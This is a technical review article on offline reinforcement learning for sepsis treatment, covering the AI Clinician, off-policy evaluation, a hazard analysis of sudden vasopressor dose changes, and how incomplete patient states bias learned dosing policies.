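# Why treatment policies learned from patient records recommend unsafe care: faults in state, reward, cost, tuning and data

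## How a treatment policy is learned from patient records

Offline reinforcement learning derives a decision rule, or policy, from a fixed set of past records, without trying any action on a new patient. In medicine, the records are mostly hospital charts, and the policy maps a patient's condition to a recommended treatment. Researchers have applied the method to mechanical ventilation, schizophrenia and stroke, and especially to the dosing of fluids and blood pressure drugs in sepsis. Some of the resulting policies recommend treatment that clinicians consider dangerous. A 2021 safety analysis traced such recommendations in one sepsis model to five faults in its development: insufficient patient features, a coarse reward, an inappropriate cost function, untuned hyperparameters and inappropriate training data.

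### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and too little blood reaches the organs. Besides treating the infection, doctors restore circulation in two main ways. Intravenous fluids refill the vessels, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine, narrow them to raise blood pressure. Excess fluid can do harm by accumulating in the lungs and other tissues, and too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to risk bleeding or stroke.

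How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when, is unsettled. The current international guideline, from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), keeps the older advice to give at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, which is about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. The review *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* notes that this is only a conditional recommendation, based on low-certainty evidence. Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor, with an initial target of about 65 mmHg for mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat). Two large trials, CLASSIC and CLOVERS, compared a restrictive fluid strategy with a comparator, and neither found a significant difference in mortality, according to another 2026 review, *Sepsis*. Practice varies, and *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, a paper on a further trial, attributes this to the lack of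 robust data.

Doctors also adjust the dose repeatedly through the day and night, and the right dose at noon depends partly on what the patient received at eight. The outcome that matters, survival, may not be known until days after a series of these decisions, and Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) caution in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that shorter-term goals, such as a particular blood pressure, may not track it closely. Ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known correct answers, is poorly suited to this problem because nobody can label the correct dose. Reinforcement learning needs only the sequence of treatments and some score for the outcome.

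### States, actions and Q-values

Such a sequence is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The state is the set of numbers that describe the patient at one time step, such as blood pressure, heart rate and lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues run short of oxygen). The action is the treatment chosen at that step. The transition probabilities are the chances of moving to each possible next state, given the current state and action. The reward is a number that scores each step or the final outcome. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

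"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) argue in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that this is not restrictive in itself, since a designer can always put a summary of the history into the state. But if the designer leaves out the six litres of fluid that a patient has already received, no policy built on that state can treat this patient differently from an otherwise identical patient who has received none.

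A policy's value is the average total discounted reward that patients would receive under it. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward when a patient in state s receives treatment a now and the policy chooses every later treatment. The best treatment in each state is the one with the highest Q-value under the best possible policy, so the difficulty lies in estimating those Q-values.

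Q-learning does this one recorded step at a time. For each step in the charts the algorithm looks up its present estimate and shifts it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward at that step, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum runs over all treatments a′ available in s′. The first two terms in the bracket form the target, a revised estimate of the treatment's value. The learning rate α sets how far a single record moves the current estimate towards that target.

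Suppose the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. A patient with low blood pressure receives some fluid and a small dose of norepinephrine. The Q-value of this treatment in this state is 40. Four hours later the patient is in a better state, where the best available treatment has a Q-value of 60. There is no reward yet, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. This is 19.4 above the current Q-value, which rises by a tenth of that difference to 41.94. A second patient in the same starting state gets the same treatment and dies within four hours. There is no next state, so the target is −100. This is 141.94 below the current Q-value, which falls by a tenth of that difference to about 27.7.

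The first of these updates used the next state's estimated value, 60, rather than an outcome, and that estimate had itself come from later states. This is how a death on the third day can lower the Q-value of a decision made on the first. An error in one estimate can spread to earlier estimates in the same way.

Riachi and colleagues state that, in theory, Q-learning converges on the correct values if every combination of state and action occurs infinitely often. But a hospital database is finite, and doctors avoid many treatments in any given state. The records therefore contain almost no examples of some combinations, and the Q-values for those can be far too high.

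### The AI Clinician

Most later sepsis studies copied all or part of the design that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The team built their system, the AI Clinician, using 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from one Boston hospital. They tested it separately on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals.

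The researchers first divided each patient's chart into 4-hour steps, starting up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis and ending up to 48 hours after it, for at most 18 steps. For each step they extracted 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors already given. When a variable had several readings in one step, they averaged them (as with heart rate) or added them up (as with urine output).

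The researchers then defined the model's states. They used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort the patient-steps into 750 groups with similar measurements, and added two end states for death and discharge. The model identifies a patient's condition only by cluster number, so any two patients in the same cluster get the same recommendation, even if they differ in ways the clusters don't capture. More clusters would have reduced this problem, but with more than about 1,000, many would have held very few patients.

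Komorowski and colleagues defined each action by the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given within a step. They split each into five levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors had given.

| Level | Intravenous fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
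| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Combining five dose levels of one drug with five of the other gives the 25 actions that have been standard since. The levels vary in width, with level 2 of fluid spanning 50 millilitres and level 5 covering every dose from just over half a litre up. The model converts a recommended level back into a dose using the median of its range.

The reward was +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, −100 if not, and zero at every earlier step. With a discount factor of 0.99, survival at the end of an 18-step record is still worth about 84 points at the first step, so late deaths count nearly as much as early ones. The reward does not penalize a jump from no vasopressor to the top dose any more than a small adjustment if the patient's chance of survival is the same.

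With only 750 clusters and 25 actions, the researchers could estimate transition probabilities by counting, so they did not need Q-learning's record-by-record updates. Using 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions, they counted how often each action in each cluster led to each other cluster. They discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which kept the policy to treatments doctors had chosen reasonably often. They then found the policy by policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, calculates the value of following it, switches every state to the action that then looks best, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

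They built 500 such models from different random selections of the data and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. They then evaluated this policy on data from the 128 other hospitals, using survival to hospital discharge because 90-day survival was unavailable. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinician policy, which represents how doctors had treated these patients. The chosen policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in those hospitals had been on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy.

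Values on this scale are easier to judge when converted to death rates. If a fraction m of patients die, the average reward is 100 × (1 − 2m), which discounting reduces somewhat. Gottesman and colleagues use the same conversion for their sepsis cohort. The clinicians' value of 56.9 fits the 16.4% hospital mortality in the test data well. The policy's value of 84.5 would mean a mortality below 4% for any record of ten steps or more. No change in fluid and vasopressor dosing has brought mortality near that level in a trial, which is a reason to examine how such estimates arise.

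Researchers have continued to use this template. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies of sepsis. Eleven of them used 4-hour steps, and one of those 11 also used 1-hour steps.

### Neural networks in place of clusters

A parallel line of work removed the clustering, the crudest part of the design. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) fed the 47 measurements from each 4-hour step directly into a neural network with two hidden layers. The network output 25 Q-values, one for each cell of the same kind of dose grid. The reward was again all or nothing, +15 for a patient who survived the hospital stay and −15 for one who died.

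A network has no table of Q-values to update directly, so training adjusts its weights to make a training loss small on average over the recorded steps. The loss is the squared difference between the network's current output and the target from the Q-learning update, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). (The 2021 safety analysis calls this loss the "cost function", but it is unrelated to a safety cost, which is a separate score for harmful states or actions.) Plain networks of this type often overestimate Q-values, so Raghu and colleagues added a standard correction in which one network picks the best next action and a second supplies its value.

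With a network, two patients who would have shared a cluster can have different Q-values because their lactate differs. But the network also produces a Q-value for all 25 treatments in every possible state, including treatments that no doctor in the database ever gave to a similar patient. The designer can't tell from the Q-values alone which treatments lack data. A table of counts shows these gaps, so the designer can block those treatments, as Komorowski and colleagues did with their threshold of five.

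Raghu and colleagues estimated that their policy could lower hospital mortality by up to 3.6%, from a baseline of 13.7%. In a second paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), the team added small intermediate rewards for improvement in lactate and in the SOFA score, a 0 to 24 scale of organ failure. For patients with scores above 15, for whom a wrong dose is most dangerous, the policy differed from what doctors did, and survival was no longer highest when doctors' treatment matched it. The researchers attributed this to the scarcity of such patients in the data and advised that relying on the model for them might be unwise.

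### Estimating a policy's value from old records

All of these value estimates come from off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how well a new policy would have done. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it inherently difficult because it requires estimating what would have happened if the doctors had acted differently, and the charts contain only what they did.

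The commonest method in the sepsis literature is weighted importance sampling (WIS), the one that Komorowski and colleagues used and still one of three standard measures in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025). The idea is to give more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. For each step of a patient's record, divide the probability that the new policy assigns to the recorded treatment by the probability that the clinician policy assigns to it. Multiply these ratios over all the steps and the result is that patient's weight, w. If G is the patient's total discounted reward, the estimate over n patients is

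WIS = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

In an example with two patients, two steps each and no discounting, doctors had a 0.5 probability of giving the first patient's first treatment and a 0.4 probability of giving the second. The new policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, so the ratios are 1.8 and 2, and their product, the weight, is 3.6. This patient survived, so G is +100. For the other patient, the doctors' probabilities were 0.5 and 0.25 and the new policy's are 0.1 and 0.5, so the ratios are 0.2 and 2 and the weight is 0.4. This patient died, so G is −100. The simple average of the two outcomes is zero, but the WIS estimate is (360 − 40) / 4 = 80, because the survivor's treatments matched the new policy more closely and that outcome therefore gets more weight.

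Eighty is a fine score, but it rests almost wholly on one person. The effective sample size (ESS) expresses this as a number:

ESS = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

With weights of 3.6 and 0.4 it comes to 16 / 13.12, or about 1.2 patients. Equal weights would have given 2.

Long records make the problem much worse because each patient's weight is a product over every step. When a policy always names a single treatment, one disagreement with the doctors in 18 steps multiplies the weight by zero and removes the patient from the estimate. Researchers therefore soften the policy for evaluation. For the AI Clinician, they assumed that the policy would give the recommended treatment 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the 24 alternatives. Every patient then keeps some weight, but with the doctors' probabilities held equal, a single disagreement still cuts that weight by a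 factor of about 2,400. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a sepsis policy without softening it and found that, on average, 25 of 3,855 patients had any weight.

The main alternative is fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which trains a model to predict the new policy's total reward. It works like Q-learning, except that the target uses the predicted value of the treatments the new policy would choose in the next state, instead of the highest predicted value. The final estimate is the average prediction over patients' first states. FQE needs no importance weights, but its predictions must be accurate even for treatments that seldom appear in the records. In a study of stroke drugs, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) turned to FQE after finding an effective sample size of 0.21%, equivalent to about 94 of 44,894 patients. Rhee described FQE as the least problematic choice available,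 but not free of assumptions.

### What "unsafe" means

A recommendation is unsafe when clinicians judge it likely to harm the patient. It can be unsafe even if its estimated value is high, or safe even if that value is low.

Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis policy that tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which makes little clinical sense. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the recorded treatments had poor Q-values. Withholding treatment had hardly ever been tried, so it had no record of bad outcomes. When the researchers compared several policies with one weighted estimator, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored best, because the only patients whose care matched it were those well enough to need neither. In the 2018 study, the clinician policy scored far below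 the AI Clinician, but few people would conclude from this that ordinary intensive care is the more dangerous of the two.

Since value cannot define safety, someone has to write the definition down. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a group that included some of the AI Clinician's developers, did so from expert opinion and the medical literature. They named four hazardous decisions:

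- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure;
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure is already high;
- giving no fluid when both blood pressure and central venous pressure (a rough guide to how full the circulation is) are low;
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who already carries a large surplus.

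Even these four decisions are not always clearly unsafe. Low blood pressure has no agreed threshold, so the researchers repeated their analysis over a range of cut-offs. The doctors in the records also made the first decision, leaving low blood pressure untreated, in 53.7% of the instances where mean arterial pressure was under 55 mmHg. Some of those were probably mistakes. Others may have been deliberate, because the untreated patients tended to be less ill by other measures, and Festor and colleagues suggest that their doctors chose to tolerate a low reading. Labelling a type of decision unsafe is therefore a clinical judgement, which can be wrong for a particular patient.

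The number of hazardous decisions a policy makes is a better guide to its danger than its estimated value. When Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for four hazardous decisions, the new policy made fewer of them, but its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90. They had expected the fall because the new reward subtracts points that the old one did not. Anyone comparing the two policies by estimated value alone would have chosen the original, which made more of the hazardous decisions.

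## Sudden vasopressor changes traced to five causes in a sepsis model

The four hazardous decisions named by Festor and colleagues each involve a single dose. Two consecutive doses can also be dangerous together, even if a doctor might defend either one alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) counted how often a learned policy moved a patient from no vasopressor to the top dose, or back, in one step. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) then included that result in the hazard analysis that produced the five causes.

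Norepinephrine acts quickly and wears off quickly. Its half-life, the time its concentration in the body takes to halve, is seconds to minutes. With a half-life of two minutes, only about 3% of the drug would remain ten minutes after the infusion stopped. A patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug can therefore develop dangerously low blood pressure soon after a steep dose cut. A steep dose increase can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. The 2021 hazard table also lists strokes for changes in either direction, kidney failure and heart attack for a sharp drop, and fluid in the lungs for a sharp rise.

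Staff normally change the dose gradually for this reason. The American prescribing label for norepinephrine, as held in the DrugCentral database, calls for blood pressure checks every two minutes at the start of treatment until the drug has the desired effect, and a gradual reduction at the end. Another norepinephrine label, on MedPath, warns of marked hypotension if the drug is stopped suddenly. Jia and colleagues tested only vasopressors because intravenous fluids have a half-life measured in hours.

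### The model and its place in the clinic

Jia and colleagues tested a version of the neural network from the second paper by Raghu and colleagues, which used intermediate rewards for lactate and SOFA score. They retrained it on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and kept the 4-hour steps, the 25 actions and the final reward of +15 or −15. They based that reward on survival to 90 days instead of survival in hospital, because some patients who are unlikely to live choose to go home. They also removed the time-step number from the patient features, leaving 47, because doctors do not stop treating someone merely because treatment has gone on for a long time. They later called the result the "original policy", although it is their own adaptation.

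The 2021 paper also describes how a hospital would use the model. A doctor first chooses a dose unaided, then sees the model's recommendation and makes a final decision, which a nurse carries out. Most advisory systems show the recommendation first, but this order would let a later trial record how often the recommendation changes a doctor's decision, including from a right dose to a wrong one.

### From guidewords to five causes

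To find what could go wrong in this workflow, the team used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which Pumfrey (1999) describes in detail in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*. SHARD is a software version of a technique that chemical engineers use to study flows through a plant. The analyst asks how each flow of information might depart from what the designers intended, using five guidewords: omission, commission (something happens that nobody intended), early, late and incorrect.

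Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers applied these words to giving the vasopressor, the last activity in the workflow. "Omission" meant that the patient receives no vasopressor, "commission" that the patient receives it unnecessarily, and "late" that it is delayed. "Incorrect" covered three hazards: the wrong drug, a wrong single dose, and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. The team skipped "early" because researchers are still studying whether giving vasopressors earlier helps.

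They then worked backwards from each hazard. If the dose drops suddenly, the fault may lie in the last activity, for example because the line has kinked or the nurse has adjusted the pump wrongly. If the nurse carried out the order correctly, the doctor may have ordered the drop, perhaps by accepting the model's recommendation without enough thought, a habit known as automation bias. The model may have recommended the drop because someone entered another patient's data, or because of a fault in its development. The team found 19 possible causes of sudden changes. Five of them, numbers 10 to 14, concern the model's development, and the team wrote a safety requirement for each of these.

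| Possible cause | Requirement | How the original policy met it, according to the team |
|---|---|---|
| 10. Features do not represent the patient's condition well enough | R1. Features sufficient to allow control of sudden dose changes | 47 features, including vital signs, laboratory results, and fluids and vasopressors received |
| 11. Coarse reward | R2. A reward that allows recognition of the desired clinical outcome | 90-day survival, plus intermediate rewards for SOFA score and lactate |
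| 12. Inappropriate cost function (training loss) | R3. A training loss that penalises hazardous behaviour | Standard loss, plus a penalty on extreme Q-values |
| 13. Hyperparameters not optimised | R4. Hyperparameters optimised on validation data | Manual tuning on validation data |
| 14. Inappropriate training data | R5. A patient group defined by recognised criteria | Sepsis-3 criteria: suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2 |

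R0 sits above these five and requires sudden changes in the recommended dose to be "close to clinician practice", but it sets no numerical limit.

The hazard table lists these causes only as "possible". The team drew them up from general knowledge of how such models are built, not by examining a faulty model. The complete hazard tables in Jia's thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), list the same five causes for a wrong single dose as well as for a sudden drop and a sudden rise. They would fit almost any unsafe recommendation from a learned policy. That makes the list useful as a checklist, but the list alone gives no reason to blame one of the five for sudden changes more than another.

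### The test on 2,160 patients

Jia and colleagues compared the original policy with the clinician policy on 2,160 patients held out from training. For each patient, they found the largest change in vasopressor dose between consecutive 4-hour steps. They numbered the dose levels from 0 to 4 and represented each by its median.

| Vasopressor level | Range (µg/kg/min) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
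| 1 | 0.002–0.079 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.2 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.201–0.449 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.45–1.005 | 0.786 |

They counted a change in vasopressor dose as hazardous if it exceeded 0.75 µg/kg/min in one step. This is a large change, since doctors usually regard a norepinephrine dose above 0.5 as high and rarely go above 1.0. Using these medians, only a move between level 0 and level 4 exceeds the threshold.

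Under the clinician policy 60 patients, about 3%, had such a change. Under the original policy 756 did, or 35%. (The 2020 paper gives 57 patients for the clinicians, which makes no practical difference.)

Before this test, the team had recorded all five requirements, R1 to R5, as met. A developer who stopped there would have approved a policy that made the most extreme change possible in over a third of patients. Jia and colleagues had said that meeting the five would not remove the need to test R0 directly, and the result supports this. It also shows how loosely the requirements can be read. The team counted R3, which requires a loss that penalises hazardous behaviour, as met, although the penalty in the loss applied only to Q-values beyond ±20 and was unrelated to doses.

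The counts of sudden changes may include gradual ones, because the recorded dose is the highest within each four-hour period. A doctor who raised norepinephrine in small steps from nothing to 0.8 between noon and four o'clock would appear to have made one jump, and some of the 60 clinician cases may be of this kind. A nurse could likewise reach a recommended top dose gradually, so we can't tell a safe increase from a dangerous one with a time step this long. Jia accepts that there is no "right" time step and chose four hours partly to allow direct comparison with the earlier model.

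The patients in the charts were also treated by doctors, not by the policy. If the policy recommends the top dose at noon and the doctor gave none, the state at four o'clock is that of an untreated patient, and the policy's next recommendation is based on that state. The recommendations therefore don't form a course of treatment that anyone would have followed. Even so, neither limitation looks large enough to explain a gap between 3% and 35%.

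### The modified policy

Jia and colleagues then made two changes and trained the network again. They added a feature to the state, the change in vasopressor dose relative to the previous step, so that the network could take account of how the dose was moving. They also added a term to the training loss, which became

L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ × max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ × max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

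θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over recorded steps. The first term is the usual squared error, the second is the existing penalty on Q-values beyond ±20, and the third is new. V_change is the vasopressor dose the network recommends at the current step (the dose in the treatment with the highest Q-value) minus the dose at the previous step. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the two penalties count relative to the first term.

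If a patient is on no vasopressor and the network recommends level 4, V_change is 0.786. This exceeds the threshold of 0.75 by 0.036, so the penalty is 0.036 × λ₂. The penalty is zero for any change of 0.75 or less.

| Policy | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
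| Modified | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The number of patients with a sudden major change fell by 77.5% under the modified policy. It was still nearly three times the clinicians' number, but Jia and colleagues judged that the policy met R0. R0 sets no numerical limit, so a stricter reader could conclude from the same data that the policy had not met it.

The modified policy also recommended vasopressors less often, which gives it fewer chances to change the dose suddenly. A policy that never went above level 3 would have a largest possible change of 0.27 and a perfect score on this test, but it would leave some patients in severe shock undertreated. The hazard analysis covers such errors under other headings, but the team tested only for sudden changes and left the other hazards for later work. The fall from 35% to 8% is therefore good evidence about sudden changes, but it doesn't show whether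 the fix made another hazard worse.

### Estimated value favoured the less safe policy

The original policy has the highest value in the last column of the table. The team estimated the values of the learned policies by fitting a model of how patients move from state to state, using it to project what would follow under each policy, and averaging the total discounted reward over the test patients. The clinicians' 7.16 is the average reward in the records, so the two learned policies are easier to compare with each other than with the clinicians.

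The original policy's value was 3.74 above the clinicians' and the modified policy's was 0.91 above, so the fix removed about three quarters of the apparent benefit. Jia and colleagues put their penalty in the training loss, so they scored both policies by the same reward. The fall therefore did not come from a change in the reward, unlike the one Festor and colleagues saw in the retrained AI Clinician.

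The original policy's higher estimated value is more likely to come from a shortage of data on sudden vasopressor changes than from a benefit to patients of its more abrupt and more frequent vasopressor use. Doctors made a change this large in only about 3% of the test patients, and if the training records are similar, they contain few examples of what follows one. The reward also reflects harm from such a change only if the patient's SOFA score or lactate has worsened by the next step or the patient later dies. Jia and colleagues didn't treat the higher value as a reason to prefer the original policy, and described the modified one as safer because it avoided sudden changes.

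Two other checks in the papers were no better at exposing the problem. The team plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose the doctor gave. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, which they took as a sign that the policy was effective. But the plot had the same shape for both learned policies, so it could not have revealed the problem with the original.

They also trained random forests, a simpler kind of model, to imitate the clinicians' and the modified policy's decisions and show which features mattered most. The SOFA score ranked first for both, and gender and readmission mattered little, which is clinically sensible. However, the forests predicted only whether a patient would receive any vasopressor, so a policy could pass this check while alternating between no vasopressor and the maximum dose.

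### What the fix can show about the causes

In the thesis, Jia credits the improvement to R1 and R3, the requirements for features and loss. Because the team made both changes together, the results can't be used to tell how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take two more policies, one with only the new feature and one with only the new penalty. Each policy would also need several training runs, because networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can end up with different policies. The papers give results for one original and one modified policy.

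There are reasons to doubt how much each change contributed. Jia and colleagues blamed sudden changes on policies that consider only the patient's current state, and *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated benchmark built from real patient records, cites them for the same point. Yet the thesis lists the maximum vasopressor dose over four hours among the original policy's 47 features. (The feature list that Raghu and colleagues published for their own model does not include it.) If those are the four hours before the decision, the state already included the dose needed to recognise a jump. If they are the four hours that the decision covers, the state included the dose that the policy was supposed to choose, which would be a more serious fault.

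The new feature is also a poor substitute for the previous dose, because it records only the latest dose change. That change is zero both for a patient who has been on 0.786 for the last eight hours and for one who has had no vasopressor in that time. Moving to level 4 would be no change for the first patient and the largest possible change for the second. The feature shows whether the dose has been rising or falling, which may help, but a policy needs the dose itself to avoid sudden changes. The original policy apparently had that information and still made sudden changes in 35% of patients, so the lack of any penalty is the more likely fault.

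The penalty is also hard for a network to learn from. Training adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, so a term can guide it only if small changes in the weights alter that term. V_change depends on which treatment has the highest Q-value (an argmax), and a small change in the weights often leaves the same treatment on top. Suppose the Q-value is 9.8 for the top dose and 9.1 for no vasopressor, and a small adjustment makes them 9.79 and 9.11. The top dose still comes first, so V_change is still 0.786 and the penalty is still 0.036 × λ₂. Its gradient, the slope that training follows, is therefore zero. The penalty changes only when the two treatments swap places, and then it changes all at once.

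As printed, the formula gives ordinary gradient-based training no signal to avoid sudden changes. The papers describe the term as a penalty on "the output Q-values", and a program that directly lowered the Q-value of a treatment that changed the dose suddenly would work. So would one that replaced the single recommended dose with an average of all the doses, weighted by their Q-values, because that average changes smoothly. Neither paper explains how the penalty affected the weights. If the program followed the printed formula, the drop from 35% to 8% must have come from the new feature, chance differences between training runs, or the team's choice of settings, which the penalty could have influenced by adding to the validation error.

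Even if the penalty works as intended, the 0.75 threshold misses some large dose changes. A move from level 1 to level 4 raises the dose from 0.04 to 0.786, almost a twentyfold increase. The difference is 0.746, just under the threshold, so the loss does not penalise it and the test does not count it. A policy could learn to give a low dose of norepinephrine before every increase to the maximum, and its count of sudden changes would be zero. It is unknown whether the modified policy did anything like this, because the published counts only separate changes above and below 0.75. A count of changes above 0.5 would also have included moves to level 4 from levels 1 and 2.

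The fix did not involve the other three causes. The reward already included intermediate terms for SOFA score and lactate, and the team used the same reward for both policies. For R4, they tried several hyperparameter values by hand and kept those with the lowest validation error, which can favour an unsafe policy if the error does not measure harm. For R5, they used the standard definition of sepsis and excluded, among others, children and patients whose treatment doctors may have withdrawn. These criteria do not ensure that the data contain enough abrupt dose changes for a model to learn their effects. The experiment therefore offers no evidence on whether a coarse reward, poor tuning or unsuitable data caused the sudden changes.

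## When the recorded features do not capture the patient's condition

Jia and colleagues tried to repair the state by adding the dose-change feature to their model. If the state omits something that determines which treatment a patient needs, the model gives patients with different needs the same recommendation, which will be wrong for some of them.

### The sufficiency condition

A state is sufficient if, given the state and the treatment, the patient's earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next. With h for all earlier states and treatments, the condition is

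P(s′, r | s, a, h) = P(s′, r | s, a)

This is the Markov assumption. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* that when it holds, some policy that uses only the current state does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. If the assumption fails, the best policy may depend on older measurements.

Shi and colleagues also devised a statistical test of whether the state leaves out relevant history. One model predicts the next measurements from the current state and treatment, and a second estimates the previous measurements from the same information. If the two models' errors are related, the past contains information about the future that the state lacks. They tried the test on eight weeks of hourly data from six people with type 1 diabetes, with glucose, meals and exercise as the state and insulin as the treatment. States that covered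 one, two or three hours failed, and a state that covered four hours passed. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a small dataset may not contain enough information to expose the fault.

### Two patients in one state

Suppose two patients each have a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg. The first is improving, up from 52 four hours ago. The second is deteriorating, down from 72 over the same period. The state includes the current pressure but not the earlier one, and all other measurements match. The doctor can give a moderate dose of norepinephrine or withhold it. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and no discounting, the true values might be as follows.

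| Patient | Without norepinephrine | With norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| Improving | 95% survive, Q = 90 | 90% survive, Q = 80 |
| Deteriorating | 40% survive, Q = −20 | 60% survive, Q = 20 |

The first patient, who is improving, should go without norepinephrine, and the second should get it. Suppose the records contain equal numbers of both kinds of patient, and doctors gave the drug to half of each kind. The model has only one state for all of them, so its Q-values are averages, 35 without the drug and 50 with it. It therefore recommends the drug for everyone, which lowers the improving patient's chance of survival from 95% to 90%.

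Real doctors can see the trend in the chart. If they treat 90% of deteriorating patients and 10% of improving ones, the untreated group consists mostly of improving patients and averages 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−20) = 79. The treated group averages 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26. The model now recommends withholding norepinephrine from everyone, and a deteriorating patient's chance of survival falls from 60% to 40%. More records of the same kind would not help, since they would only make the estimates of 79 and 26 more precise.

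*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes this second error as a general problem for discrete states in medicine. Healthier patients receive less treatment and still do better, so a policy learned from states that mix them with sicker patients is biased towards recommending too little fluid and vasopressor.

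To fix this, they changed which patients the clustering groups together. Using 21,189 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, they added the previous 12 hours of treatment to each patient's measurements. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find weighted sums of these variables that correlate as strongly as possible with the doctor's treatment, the patient's survival and a label for sepsis or septic shock. They clustered the patients on the five best sums, which gave 200 states.

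Liu and colleagues checked the result in the 15 states with the most septic shock by comparing the vasopressor doses of patients with and without shock in the same state. The median doses differed widely with ordinary clustering and were much closer with the new method. This check is partly circular, because the method's weights were chosen to match the doctors' treatments, and patients must have received vasopressors to meet the definition of septic shock. The plotted policies all use the new states, so the size of the bias under ordinary clustering remains unknown. Even with the new states, the policy recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than doctors gave them. The states may still mix patients whose conditions differ, as the researchers acknowledge, or doctors may use those doses too often.

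### How different patients end up with the same state

Clustering is the most obvious way to lose information about a patient's condition. K-means groups patients by their overall distance across all features, so similar values on forty unimportant measurements can outweigh a large difference in lactate. The grouping also depends on the algorithm's random starting point. Gottesman and colleagues clustered sepsis patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times from new starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy was 14%. A recommendation that changes with the random starting point is a poor basis for choosing a dose, although some of these disagreements may be harmless because the two treatments have almost equal Q-values.

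Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, tried to choose among clusterings more carefully. They produced 950 clusterings, split the data in half, and calculated each state's value under the clinician policy in both halves. They preferred clusterings in which the two values usually lay within 15 points of each other on a scale from −100 to 100. This criterion selects for states whose average outcome is stable. The state in the worked example would easily meet it, because an even mixture of improving and deteriorating patients has much the same average in both halves.

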